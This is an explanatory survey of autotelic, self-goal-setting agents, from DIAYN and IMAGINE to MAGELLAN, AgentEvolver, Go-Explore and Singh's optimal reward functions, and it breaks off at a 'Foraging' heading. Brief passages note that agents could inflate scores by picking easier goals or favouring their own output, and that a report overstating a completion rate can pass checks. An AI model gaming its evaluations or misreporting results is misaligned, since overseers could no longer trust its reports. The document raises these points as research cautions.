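DIAYN, the method that imitated the exploration of fruit flies, uses numbered skills as goals and a second network to recognise them. Methods of this kind maximise the mutual information between the skill Z and the states S that the agent visits:

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about which skill the agent is using before seeing the states it visits, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. With four equally likely skills, H(Z) is two bits. If the second network can always identify the skill from the states, no uncertainty remains and the agent scores two bits. If all four skills lead to the same states, it scores zero.

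This needs no coordinates or distance formula. The agent learns what each skill number means and how to score it, while the engineer fixes the number of skills and the program draws one at random. But nobody can use a skill number to request a particular outcome until someone has watched what the trained skill does. The formula also rewards the agent only for making its skills distinguishable, so four skills that end at neighbouring squares score just as well as four that end in the corners of the grid, as long as the second network can tell them apart.

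### Goals as programs

Gareth Wild set himself the goal of parking in every space of a supermarket's car park. His success depends on a long history of visits, and he can succeed partly. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, use this example to argue that human goals are richer than the target states used in most reinforcement learning. They represent a goal as a short program that reads the record of what a player did and returns a score.

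In one study of what people's own goals look like, participants saw a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and were asked to invent a game for one player. The researchers translated the resulting 98 games by hand into a purpose-built programming language. Each program specifies what counts as playing and how to score it, and can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. The language includes words for order in time, such as "then" and "until". For a game of throwing balls into a bin from the rug, the program would check that the player held a ball while on the rug, that the ball then flew, and that it came to rest in the bin, and would award a point for each such sequence.

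The translated games shared many parts. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 kinds of building block. The five most common kinds made up 47.5 per cent of all uses, while half of the kinds appeared only once. Participants also relied on common sense about objects. For example, some threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

The researchers then built a generator that writes new games by mutating and recombining programs and keeping those that score well. The score is based on 89 weighted features, such as whether the parts of a game relate to each other. The researchers set the weights by training the scoring function to tell the human-made games from randomly damaged copies. To keep the games varied, the generator sorts them into niches by general type and keeps the best game in each.

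A hundred people rated games on seven qualities without knowing where each game came from. When generated games fell in the same niches as human ones, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly on any quality. Raters found generated games from niches that no participant had filled to be less human-like, harder to understand and less fun than the human games. Many of these generated games combined sensible parts, such as throwing a golf ball and placing blocks, that did not form a coherent game. The generator is therefore better at varying the kinds of goal people have already shown it than at inventing new kinds.

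The model generates goals but does not pursue them, so it covers only one of the four autotelic abilities. The researchers supplied the language for writing goals, including tests such as whether one object is on another. A program written in this language can score behaviour only in an environment that provides this information.

### Sentences and imagined goals

The participants had described their games in ordinary words, and an agent can also use a sentence directly as its goal. If the goal is "put the cylinder in the drawer", the colour of the sky doesn't matter. "Grow any blue object" covers many outcomes, and "open the yellow door after you open a purple door" sets an order. The scoring function becomes a classifier, a network that outputs yes or no depending on whether it judges the sentence true of what happened. Making this judgement is harder than measuring a distance, and it complicates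 relabelling, because the agent has to recognise which sentences an attempt has made true.

IMAGINE, the 2020 program that recombines sentences, learned its classifier from a social partner who described in words what it had just done. Suppose the partner has told it that it grasped a red plant, grasped a blue plant and grew a blue plant. Because "red" and "blue" can fill the same position in a sentence, IMAGINE proposes "grow the red plant", which it has never seen happen and the partner has never mentioned. The policy network must then generalise from growing blue plants to growing red ones, and the classifier network must judge a sentence for which it has no examples. Colas and colleagues report that imagined goals improved exploration and generalisation.

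Recombination can just as easily produce an impossible goal, such as "grow the red lamp". Teodorescu and colleagues point out that language lets an agent define many such goals. Trying to grow a lamp may still lead to something new, but an agent that cannot tell lamps from plants will waste most of its practice.

IMAGINE learned to represent, generate and solve its goals, but it learned language from scratch, so it had only the small vocabulary of its own world. Teodorescu and colleagues suggested starting from a large language model, a network already trained on a great deal of human text, and refining the model's knowledge through exploration. Researchers have since taken up this approach.

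### Predicting progress across thousands of goals

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, tested it in Little-Zoo, a text version of IMAGINE's environment. The agent reads a description of the scene and chooses among eight actions, such as going to an object or grasping it. Its goals range from grasping things to growing plants, herbivores and carnivores. Each goal pairs an instruction with a scene, and most pairs are impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it first has to obtain plants, which need water to grow.

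The experiment used 25,000 goals. By the researchers' proportions, 20,000 of them were impossible, 4,000 involved grasping, and the rest involved plants (800), herbivores (175) or carnivores (25). The agent had 500,000 attempts, an average of 20 per goal, which is too few to measure learning progress separately for each one.

MAGELLAN predicts an agent's progress on each goal. It uses two copies of the same small language model, Flan-T5, which has 248 million parameters. One copy acts, while the other reads a goal and estimates the probability that the agent would succeed at it. This second copy trains on the outcomes of recent attempts. The program also keeps older versions of it, and measures progress on a goal by how far the old and new estimates differ. Similar goals have similar representations inside the network, so practising a goal that involves one plant also changes the estimates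 for goals that involve plants the agent hasn't tried. The agent at first chooses goals entirely at random, then gradually reduces the random share to 20 per cent and chooses the rest in proportion to their estimated progress.

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with random choice, with a separate record of progress for each goal, and with a method that tracked progress in five expert-defined groups, four for the families of achievable goals and one for all the impossible goals. They ran each method eight times. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups to reach a 90 per cent success rate in every family. The method with those groups learned faster, which is unsurprising, since it could drop all the impossible goals together.

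The predictions were also accurate for goals that the agent had never practised. On average, they missed the true success rate by 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for separate records, which assume zero for any new goal. They were least accurate for carnivore goals, with an error of 0.30. Results were poor when the researchers froze the language model behind the estimator and trained only a small network on top of it. Before training, the model's representations of the goals formed no visible groups, so knowledge from text alone was not enough to show which goals were alike in this world.

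MAGELLAN learns to select goals and achieve them, and learns an internal representation of the sentences that describe them. The designers still supply the list of goals and the test of success, so unlike IMAGINE, it never invents a goal. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled world to open-ended learning in the real world.

### Language models that propose and judge goals

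Other recent systems let a language model write the goals. The model can produce endless tasks, so these systems need a way to discard bad ones. *Is this machine playing?* lists three that researchers have used: a judgement of how interesting a task is, the rewards that attempts at it earn, and a check that a computer can run. In *GenericAgent* (2026), the agent proposes its own tasks and selects among them using a formula that people wrote. Its planner scores each task by a weighted sum of four quantities. One depends on how many skills the agent already has in the task's category, and another on how often it has used the relevant skill. The resulting list must cover at least four categories, which prevents the agent from specialising too narrowly.

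Difficulty is another common filter. Language-model agents usually train by making several attempts at the same task and comparing the results, and they learn nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, measures how informative a pass-or-fail task is by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and zero for one it always or never solves. Like selection by prediction error, this measure can favour tasks with random outcomes, since guessing a coin toss also scores 0.25.

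Judging whether a goal has been met is often harder than proposing one. A computer can check a sum or run a piece of code, but many office tasks have no such test. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92 per cent when the correct figure from the underlying data is 78. The report passes a check that the file exists, and a language model judging it as a whole may well accept it, because such verdicts depend partly on presentation. Jiang adds that models reportedly favor their own output, which matters if an agent judges its own work.

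AgentEvolver, a system from Alibaba (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), addresses both problems by exploring before it sets a task. It starts with software that an agent can operate but that comes with no tasks or rewards. A language model tries things out in the software, first broadly and then in more depth. A model then reads the record of what happened and writes a task that part of the record solves. The system reruns that solution and discards the task if the solution fails. A judge later compares the trained agent's attempts with the stored solution instead of scoring them without a reference. The method resembles hindsight relabelling in that the outcome comes before the goal.

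Zhai and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and tested them on two sets of multi-step tasks, AppWorld and BFCL v3. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over eight attempts and both sets.

| Training | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 29.8 |
| Generated tasks | 36.1 | 52.3 |
| The benchmarks' own tasks | 37.5 | 57.4 |
| Generated and own tasks together | 43.6 | 60.7 |
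| Generated tasks, with two further training methods | 45.2 | 57.6 |

The gain over the untrained models mainly shows that practice helps. Comparing the generated tasks with the benchmarks' own is a better test of their quality, and training on them works nearly as well. With the generated tasks, the smaller model scored higher on AppWorld (23.2 against 16.1 per cent) and lower on BFCL (49.0 against 58.8). The last row can't be compared with the third because it also includes methods for reusing past experience and for crediting individual steps.

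Training worked well only when the judge had access to stored solutions. With a plain language model as judge, training barely improved the agent, even on the same tasks. Explicit scoring rules helped, and adding the solutions brought performance close to that of training on human-made data. The agents' learning transferred only partly to other tasks. The larger model, trained on tasks from AppWorld, solved 56.0 per cent of BFCL, up from 41.6 per cent before training. But the smaller model, trained on tasks from BFCL, solved 1.2 per cent of AppWorld, slightly less than the 1.8 per cent it solved before training.

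Zhai and colleagues describe AgentEvolver as driven by curiosity and "self-questioning", but the model being trained doesn't write its own tasks. A separate model, Qwen-Plus, explores the software and writes them, and a much larger one, with 235 billion parameters, judges the attempts. People supply a description of the software's objects and operations, along with preferences about the difficulty and style of the tasks. Of the four abilities, the trained model has only the last, learning to achieve goals. As with Agent57, the system counts as autotelic only if we define the agent broadly enough to include the models that write the tasks and judge the attempts.

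For every system, Jiang's survey records who or what chooses the goals, provides the feedback and writes the update. The options are a person during training, something that people fixed beforehand, the environment, or the agent itself. AgentEvolver's task-writer and judge were fixed beforehand. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system that Jiang classes as self-play, the agent being trained creates the tasks. Jiang insists that the final test use goals outside the agent's control, whoever sets the practice goals, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by choosing easier ones.

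## How does this differ from learning from an external reward, and when does it do better?

A reward-driven learner and an autotelic agent can have the same body, neural network and learning algorithm, but they face different problems. In the survey by Colas and colleagues, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem comes with a reward function, while an autotelic agent's problem has none, so the agent has to supply its own.

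The survey also covers an intermediate case, externally motivated goal exploration. Here an agent learns to reach many goals, but engineers supply the goals and the scoring.

| | One external reward | Externally motivated goal exploration | Autotelic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the goals? | An engineer, who sets one task | An engineer, who sets many goals | The agent |
| What does the score depend on? | What happens | What happens and the assigned goal | What happens and the goal the agent chose |
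| What does the agent maximise? | Total reward on the task | Success across the engineer's goals | Success across the goals it has discovered so far |
| When does learning stop? | When reward stops rising | When the agent has mastered the list | When no goal it can represent offers further progress |
| What measures success? | Total reward | Success on goals kept back for testing | No single measure |

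The third row hides a difficulty. Ideally, an autotelic agent would maximise its success over every goal that its environment allows. As Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, point out, the agent cannot compute that quantity, because it doesn't yet know what the goals are. It can only maximise

Σ E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | g ], summed over the goals g discovered so far

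This target changes as the agent learns. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time at ten goals and then discovers ten more that it can't yet reach, its average success rate drops to 45 per cent, although it has lost no skill and its prospects have improved.

The two kinds of agent also behave differently after a success. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers a maze with a reward at the end. If the game continues after the reward is reached, an agent that maximises reward will stay at the end or keep retracing the route, while an agent that chooses goals by what it can still learn will switch to another goal.

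### Where the agent ends

Engineers can often turn externally motivated goal exploration into an autotelic system by making the goal generator part of the agent. For Agent57, the survey's borderline case, this only requires drawing the agent's boundary differently. In the pair (z, R), z is the weighting that the program picks, and R is the resulting mixture of game score and exploration bonus.

Even if we count Agent57 as autotelic, the goals it can choose from differ little, because each one combines the same two rewards, and one of those is the score that the game's makers devised.

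### External at one remove?

Engineers wrote the rule by which Agent57 picks a weighting, just as they wrote the rule that sends a throwing arm towards goals on which it is improving. One could therefore object that such an agent pursues an engineer's objective, and that its goals are indirectly external. The objection would also apply to humans, since natural selection shaped our curiosity and would then be the source of our goals. Some researchers do use evolutionary arguments to place intrinsic and external rewards on a continuum.

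One reply distinguishes objectives about the world from objectives about the agent's own learning. Gershman calls an objective exogenous if its definition refers to no feature of the agent, and endogenous if it depends on the agent's internal state. Suppose two throwing arms follow the same learning-progress rule, but one has mastered short throws while the other has a damaged joint and is relearning them. The first will practise hitting the can, and the second will go back to short throws. If an engineer instead rewarded hitting the can, both arms would try to hit it. An engineer who writes a learning-progress rule therefore doesn't choose the arm's goal on a given day, and may be unable to predict it.

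This reply is sound but only partly answers the objection. A novelty bonus also depends on the agent's history, and an agent can receive one without representing any goal. So an agent with an endogenous objective isn't necessarily autotelic.

Gershman goes further and treats the choice of goals as a decision problem in its own right. At the lower level, the agent learns a policy for reaching its current goal. At the upper level, it chooses the goal, and a "subjective function" evaluates that choice. His main candidate for this function is expected prediction error. At each step, the prediction error is

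δ = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state) − (estimated value of the current state)

When the agent adds up these errors over an attempt, discounting later ones, the intermediate estimates cancel out. What remains is the difference between the value the agent will actually obtain, V, and the value it expected at the start, V̂:

U = V − V̂

The following invented numbers show how the agent would rank four goals.

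| Goal | Actual value V | Estimate V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easier than the agent thinks | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Harder than the agent thinks | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The agent picks the goal that is easier than it thinks and drops it once it has corrected its estimate. Because the sign of the error matters, the agent avoids goals that are harder than it thinks, whereas the rule used by Baranes and Oudeyer counts a fall in success as a reason to practise. Gershman also argues that an agent would find this function hard to cheat, because if it made every state rewarding, it would soon expect the rewards and the errors would disappear.

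In practice, the agent doesn't know V. If it did, it would correct its estimate and the difference would be zero. Without V, the agent would have to learn to predict its own surprises, perhaps from how often similar goals surprised it. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a complete algorithm, and leaves open how well it would work with very large goal spaces.

Amir and colleagues argue that if an agent's goals determine what it values, it can't use those values to select its goals. Preferences about goals would need their own explanation, and so on without end. The researchers instead propose judging a goal by whether the agent can use it. Streams of experience that are equally desirable under a goal form a group called a telic state. A goal is "telic-controllable" if the agent can reach every telic state through a finite series of changes to its policy, none larger than a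 fixed limit. They measure the size of a change by how much it alters the probabilities of the agent's experiences.

For example, checkmate is a poor goal in a chess opening because the player can't see how to work towards it. Developing the pieces and controlling the centre are goals the player can act on. When a group is out of reach, their algorithm inserts an intermediate one. They argue that this avoids the regress because being able to reach all the relevant outcomes is useful whatever the goal. But someone has to set the size limit, and the algorithm needs an initial goal to work on. It is therefore a better explanation of how an agent could make a goal more workable than of where the first goal comes from.

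Part of the dispute is only about words. Gershman concedes that any of his two-level problems can be rewritten as an ordinary one-level problem by treating the agent's internal state as part of the environment, as researchers already do with hunger. He defends the two-level version as more efficient, because the agent has much less to consider once it has a goal, though it may then persist with a bad one. If the same behaviour fits both descriptions, no experiment on behaviour alone can show that the goals are "really" the agent's own. But experiments can show whether the agent's goals change with what it has learned, whether its actions change when someone replaces the goal, and whether it produces goals that its designers never listed.

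### Measuring success when nobody set a task

If an engineer wants a ball moved, the distance it moves is an obvious measure. An arm that spent the night on projects of its own is harder to assess. The survey compares the problem to judging programs that generate images, where people often have to look at the results and say what they think. It suggests that people should ideally interact with a trained agent, set it goals and find out what it is good at. For comparing methods, it lists several indirect measures:

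- **Exploration:** how many different states the agent visited, or how many interactions from a list that the researchers consider interesting.
- **Generalisation:** how well it reaches goals that the researchers kept out of its practice.
- **Transfer:** how quickly and how well it learns an assigned task afterwards.
- **Internal representations:** what kinds of goal it generates, and in what order it learned to reach them.
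- **Robustness:** how it copes with impossible goals, distractors and changes in the environment.

Each measure brings back some of the designer's preferences. A list of interesting interactions reflects what the researchers find interesting, and a held-out goal is one they considered relevant. Transfer is the most convenient measure because it allows a direct comparison with reward-driven learners, but the survey warns against treating it as the purpose of the earlier practice. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* criticises the usual reliance on task scores in highly specific environments. It proposes asking instead whether a method reproduces the behaviour and neural activity of real animals. That is a reasonable test for a theory of animal motivation, but a robot could fail it and still be useful.

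*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tests what language-model agents know about their surroundings separately from what they achieve. Agents optimised to finish an assigned task in few steps often failed to discover details of their environment, and too little exploration limited them more than poor recall did. A task score wouldn't show this, since the agents didn't need those details for the task.

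### A deceptive maze

Self-set goals can help even when someone does have a task in mind. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot on its way to a coffee machine. If the robot earns a reward only on arrival, it may never arrive and so never learn anything. If it instead earns more as its straight-line distance to the machine shrinks, it may walk into a dead end. The paper calls this second type of reward deceptive. In the map below, the robot starts at S, the machine is at M, and each # is a wall.

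```
         1  2  3  4  5  6  7
row 3    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 2    .  #  #  #  #  #  .
row 1    .  S  .  .  .  #  M
```

The robot moves one square at a time, and its reward after each move is the negative of its straight-line distance from the machine. It starts five squares away. Three moves to the right bring it within two squares of the machine, but a wall blocks it there. The only route from the start to the machine begins to the left and takes 11 moves. On that route, the distance rises from 5 to 6.3 at the top left corner before it falls. From the dead end, the robot would need 13 moves to get closer to the machine than it already was.

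Suppose the robot makes the move that most reduces its distance to the machine 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise moves in a random direction. From the top left corner, this rule would take it most of the way to the machine and then down to it. But to reach the corner, it has to go left, up and up again, and the reward discourages all three moves. Each has a probability of 2.5 per cent, so the chance that an attempt begins with all three is 0.025³, or one in 64,000.

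Now suppose the robot picks any of the 15 open squares as its destination and scores itself only on whether it gets there. If it picks the square to the left of S and gets there, it succeeds, even though the machine is now farther away. The robot remembers the route, so the square above is only one move beyond what it can already do, and the corner is one move beyond that. It needs only one lucky move at a time, while the other robot needs three in a row. It keeps extending its routes and eventually gets along the top row and down to the machine. It wastes some practice on the squares in the dead end, and it may often fail when it aims for the machine itself, but it learns the way round by practising on the other squares.

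This maze is so small that a robot moving at random would also reach the machine, after about 400 moves on average, so the misleading reward is worse than no reward. Comparisons on deceptive tasks should include a random agent, because beating a misled learner doesn't prove that setting goals was necessary.

### Comparisons from 2018 to 2023

In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) tested goal exploration on a task with the same kind of trap. In Continuous Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. It receives 100 points at the top but loses points whenever it accelerates, so until it first reaches the top, its best-scoring policy is to stand still. Goal exploration reached the top after about 3,800 steps on average. DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, got there within 50,000 steps in only 22 or 42 per cent of trials, depending on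 how the researchers added randomness to its behaviour. But goal exploration usually succeeded during its opening phase, when its policies were random and it had not yet set any goals, so ignoring the reward was enough, as in the small maze.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down ladders, cross rooms and avoid enemies before scoring, so random behaviour is not enough to earn points. Ecoffet and colleagues' program, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has encountered. It picks one, returns to it and explores from there, then adds anything new to the archive. After further training on the routes it found, the program averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for human players. In Pitfall, it scored 6,954 points, where earlier methods had scored none under the same test conditions.

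They also simulated a robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only for doing so. PPO, a standard algorithm, never received a reward in a billion frames. Neither did a program with a novelty bonus, although it used the same description of the robot's situation as Go-Explore and had 50 times as much practice. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. This suggests that returning to a promising situation before exploring helps more than a bonus for novelty.

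However, Go-Explore is only partly a test of self-set goals. In these experiments it returned to earlier situations by restoring a saved simulator state, which a real robot can't do. It also recorded the external score and kept the better of two routes to the same situation. A variant that returns using a goal-conditioned policy is closer to an autotelic agent.

A novelty bonus can also raise scores substantially, even when the agent sets no goals. In *Deep Curiosity Search*, Stanton and Clune (2018) divided the game screen into tiles and rewarded the agent for each tile it touched for the first time in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the median score over 25 runs was 3,500, while the same algorithm without the bonus scored almost nothing. The bonus also raised the median in Seaquest, where points are easy to find, from 1,791 to 3,443. Stanton and Clune acknowledge that in a maze such an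 agent is rewarded for exploring every dead end.

Teodorescu and colleagues' experiments separate the parts of an autotelic agent more clearly. Their agent acts in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text-based world, where it may have 800 or more possible actions at each step. After each attempt, the agent gets feedback from a program called the social peer on which of 14 goals it has achieved, such as turning on the sink or making steam. The hard goals require the agent to obtain water first. The table gives average scores over ten runs. "Extra exploration" means the agent continues from where an attempt ended, either taking random actions or pursuing another goal.

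| Agent | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Favours goals of intermediate difficulty, extra exploration | 87.3 | 76.4 |
| Picks discovered goals at random, extra exploration | 77.8 | 55.5 |
| Picks discovered goals at random | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Receives the 14 goals and 100 impossible ones | 67.7 | 42.0 |
| Receives the 14 goals, no relabelling | 4.2 | 0 |

The source of the goals made little difference. Agents that picked goals at random from their own discoveries did not score significantly better than agents given a list of mostly nonsensical goals. Trying to obtain a made-up substance still led to varied behaviour, and the social peer then told the agent what it had achieved. Agents without that feedback learned almost nothing, though they also used a simpler form of memory. With the same amount of extra exploration, choosing goals by difficulty raised the score by nearly ten points.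 Even the best agent chose only among goals that the social peer recognised, so the researchers still determined which goals it could learn to pursue.

### Recent tests with language models

*ExplorationBench* (2026) tests a narrower kind of self-direction, in which language models choose their own experiments but not their own goals. One of its two artificial worlds, AlienCode, is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules. For example, a secret operation changes every whole number in a program, so an instruction to print 100 prints 127. The model receives some worked examples and a manual that is partly wrong. It has four rounds in which to run its own programs, then attempts 70 new tasks without being able to run anything.

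The researchers tested ten models three times each and ranked them by their best run. Claude Opus 5 rose from 3.8 to 89.0 per cent. With the same number of turns but no feedback from the environment, the models scored between 0.5 and 11.0 per cent. Giving every model the same fixed sequence of experiments barely helped. Nine of the ten models did worse when they were given the experiments and results from their own best run than when they chose experiments as they went along.

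This suggests that a model learns more from an experiment when it chooses that experiment based on the previous result. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the researchers compared the best of three free runs with a single replay, and luck greatly affects scores in this test. Kimi K3 had the largest gap between runs of the same model, scoring 79.0 per cent in its best run and 5.7 per cent in its worst.

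*Look Before You Leap* (2026) trained language-model agents to explore by rewarding them for covering a set of checkpoints in their environment, without giving them any tasks. They still became better at tasks than the untrained model. Agents trained only on tasks often did worse when they had a chance to explore first, which suggests they had not learned to use what they found. Because the researchers supplied the checkpoint reward, these results support training agents to explore but don't show that agents benefit from setting their own goals.

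### Where an external reward does better

If the reward is frequent and points in the right direction, an agent has little reason to ignore it. Suppose we remove the wall next to the coffee machine. A robot that moves to reduce its distance from the machine now arrives in five moves on its first attempt. A robot that picks its goals evenly from the 16 open squares aims for the machine in only one of 16 attempts, on average.

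*GEP-PG* found the same pattern in Half-Cheetah, where a simulated two-legged runner earns points at every step for its speed, minus a penalty for effort. After two million steps, goal exploration alone scored 2,105 and the better version of DDPG scored 4,961. A combination of the two scored highest, at 5,740. It used goal exploration for about the first 500 attempts to collect varied examples, then trained DDPG on them with the external reward to refine the result. The goals were related to the task, though, because the researchers had defined them by the runner's average speed and the lowest position of its head.

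An autotelic agent can fail completely when its goal space is very large. In another version of the ScienceWorld experiment, the social peer reported everything the agent had achieved instead of only the 14 goals. The agent discovered about 50,000 goals, many of them trivial variations such as one container inside another inside a third. Attempts that led to water or steam made up a tiny part of its memory, so it almost never trained on them. It scored zero, and the researchers stopped it halfway through the planned training. MAGELLAN coped with 25,000 goals by predicting which were worth practising, so the number of goals alone doesn't explain the failure.

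A tight practice budget makes both problems worse. An agent with 1,000 attempts can practise each of 10 goals 100 times, but each of 1,000 goals only once, though this matters less if practice at one goal helps with others. If someone already has the relevant knowledge, it may be better to tell the agent than to let it explore. In AlienLogic, the second world in *ExplorationBench*, models have to discover altered rules of logical proof. Models that were given all the rules scored 96 to 100 per cent, more than any model achieved by exploring. In AlienCode, however, Claude Opus 5 scored 85.2 per cent when it received the rules in advance, 89.0 when it explored on its own, and 92.9 when it explored first and then received the rules.

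## Why would evolution reward anything other than reproductive success?

Natural selection favours animals with higher fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring they leave. But a reward system that responded only to reproduction would give an animal a poor signal to learn from, because offspring arrive rarely and late. An animal that has to find out which local plants are good to eat can't wait to see how many young it raises on each. The economist Arthur Robson made a version of this argument in 2001, and Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) summarise it in *Information, evolution and utility* as a small-sample problem.

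Animals find many things rewarding besides reproductive success, and some have no obvious connection with survival. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, mention hungry rats that would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and monkeys that press a bar to look out of a window.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without food rewards. One explanation is that monkeys find handling a puzzle rewarding. This is the proximate cause, the mechanism that produces the behaviour in the individual animal. Another explanation is that monkeys with this disposition left more offspring on average than monkeys without it. This is the ultimate cause, the reason the mechanism spread. The two explanations are compatible, so a monkey can work on a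 puzzle both because it is curious and because evolution favoured curiosity.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, apply this distinction to curiosity and point out that selection can produce a drive that harms the animal. Circumstances may have changed since the drive spread, or the drive may help in most situations but reliably do damage in a few.

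Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, reject the alternative explanation that each animal learns to like exploring because exploring has led it to food. Psychologists call a reward learned in this way secondary and a built-in reward primary. Children explore very soon after birth, before they can have had much chance to connect exploring with food or comfort. A secondary reward also loses its force unless the animal keeps encountering it together with the primary one, but the opportunity to explore keeps motivating animals without that pairing. If exploring is a primary reward, selection must have made it one.

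### The optimal reward function

Singh and colleagues turned the ultimate question into a search problem. They take an agent with a fixed body and a fixed way of learning, vary only what it finds rewarding, and ask which reward function leads to the highest fitness:

r* = arg max over r in R_A of E[ F(h) ], where e ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), e⟩

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, and A(r) is that agent when it learns from the reward function r.
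- R_A is the set of reward functions that the agent could have.
- P is the probability distribution from which each agent's environment, e, is drawn.
- h is the history of one lifetime, meaning everything the agent observes and does in e.
- F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, for example the amount of food eaten.
- E is the average over environments and over chance events within a lifetime.
- r* is the optimal reward function, the member of R_A with the highest average fitness.

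The following invented numbers show how the comparison works for two equally common environments.

| Reward function | Fitness if food is there from the start | Fitness if food comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Eating and opening boxes | 55 | 35 | 45 |
| Opening boxes only | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The second reward function is optimal because it has the highest average, although agents that care only about eating do better in the first environment.

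The equation contains two searches, one inside the other. The outer search compares reward functions by the fitness of whole lifetimes, and in nature selection does this over many generations. In the inner search, the agent learns within its own lifetime which actions bring reward under the function it was given, without any access to F. Singh and colleagues expect the reward function to capture only what is common to many environments, such as the fact that food is found in boxes, while the agent learns what is particular to its own, such as the box being in the north-west corner.

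The optimal reward function, r*, never does worse on average than rewarding fitness directly. The set R_A always includes a function that rewards fitness directly, for example by giving 1 for each birth and 0 for everything else. Since r* is the best function in the set, it does at least as well as this one.

A reward function other than fitness does strictly better only if the agent is limited in some way. If an agent rewarded for fitness already behaves as well as any agent could, no other reward function can raise its fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjecture this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, though it almost follows from the meaning of "unlimited". An unlimited agent would need a perfect memory, unlimited foresight and, from birth, correct expectations about the environments it might face. No animal has these, so some other reward function can nearly always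 do better than fitness itself.

### Boxes

To see what such a reward function might look like, Singh and colleagues simulated an agent on a 6-by-6 grid, divided by barriers into four rooms. Two of the grid's four corners contain a box. The boxes stay in place during an agent's life, but their positions change from one life to the next.

A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it is half-open for one step, and the agent can eat only during that step. The food then escapes and the box stays open, with a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and satiates it for one step. The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward for every action in every situation.

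The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the boxes. They averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the step condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so no agent could gain any fitness then. The table shows the best reward function for each condition, next to the best one that depends only on hunger.

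| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, only one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
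| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the step condition, the best reward function gives a hungry agent −0.05 at almost every step, but −0.01 when a box is half-open, so opening a box makes the agent 0.04 better off for one step. While the boxes are empty, this is the only difference in reward the agent encounters, and from it the agent learns where the boxes are and how to get to them. An agent with the fitness-based function receives −0.01 whatever it does during those 10,000 steps, so it has no reason to prefer boxes to bare floor.

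When the food arrives, the first agent is already opening boxes and only has to eat. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), an earlier report of the experiment, describes its fitness rising in a nearly straight line from step 10,000. The other agent still has to discover that opening boxes leads to food, so its fitness rises slowly at first and then faster.

The best function also rewarded opening boxes in the constant condition, where food was there from the start. This is probably because eating takes two correct actions in a row, and a small reward for the first gives the agent more chances to discover the second.

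The top two rows show that, under the best functions, a meal brings more reward when both boxes are open, which favours an agent that runs back and forth between them. This works because an open box closes after ten steps on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stood by one box and waited. But a reward for opening boxes can also be too large. Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open for even longer but ate less because they didn't take the time.

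The fitness-based reward functions in the table also encourage a little exploration. The agent's estimates start close to zero, so if hunger brings a slightly negative reward, anything the agent has tried soon looks worse than anything it hasn't. When the researchers fixed the reward for hunger at exactly zero, fitness-rewarded agents did much worse. The best reward function therefore outperformed one that already gave agents some incentive to try new things.

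Singh and colleagues describe opening empty boxes as play, which is a generous description because the available reward functions could reward only eating and changing the state of the boxes. They also chose the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile. Still, the search included functions that gave no reward for opening boxes, and the best functions rewarded it in both conditions.

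### Foraging

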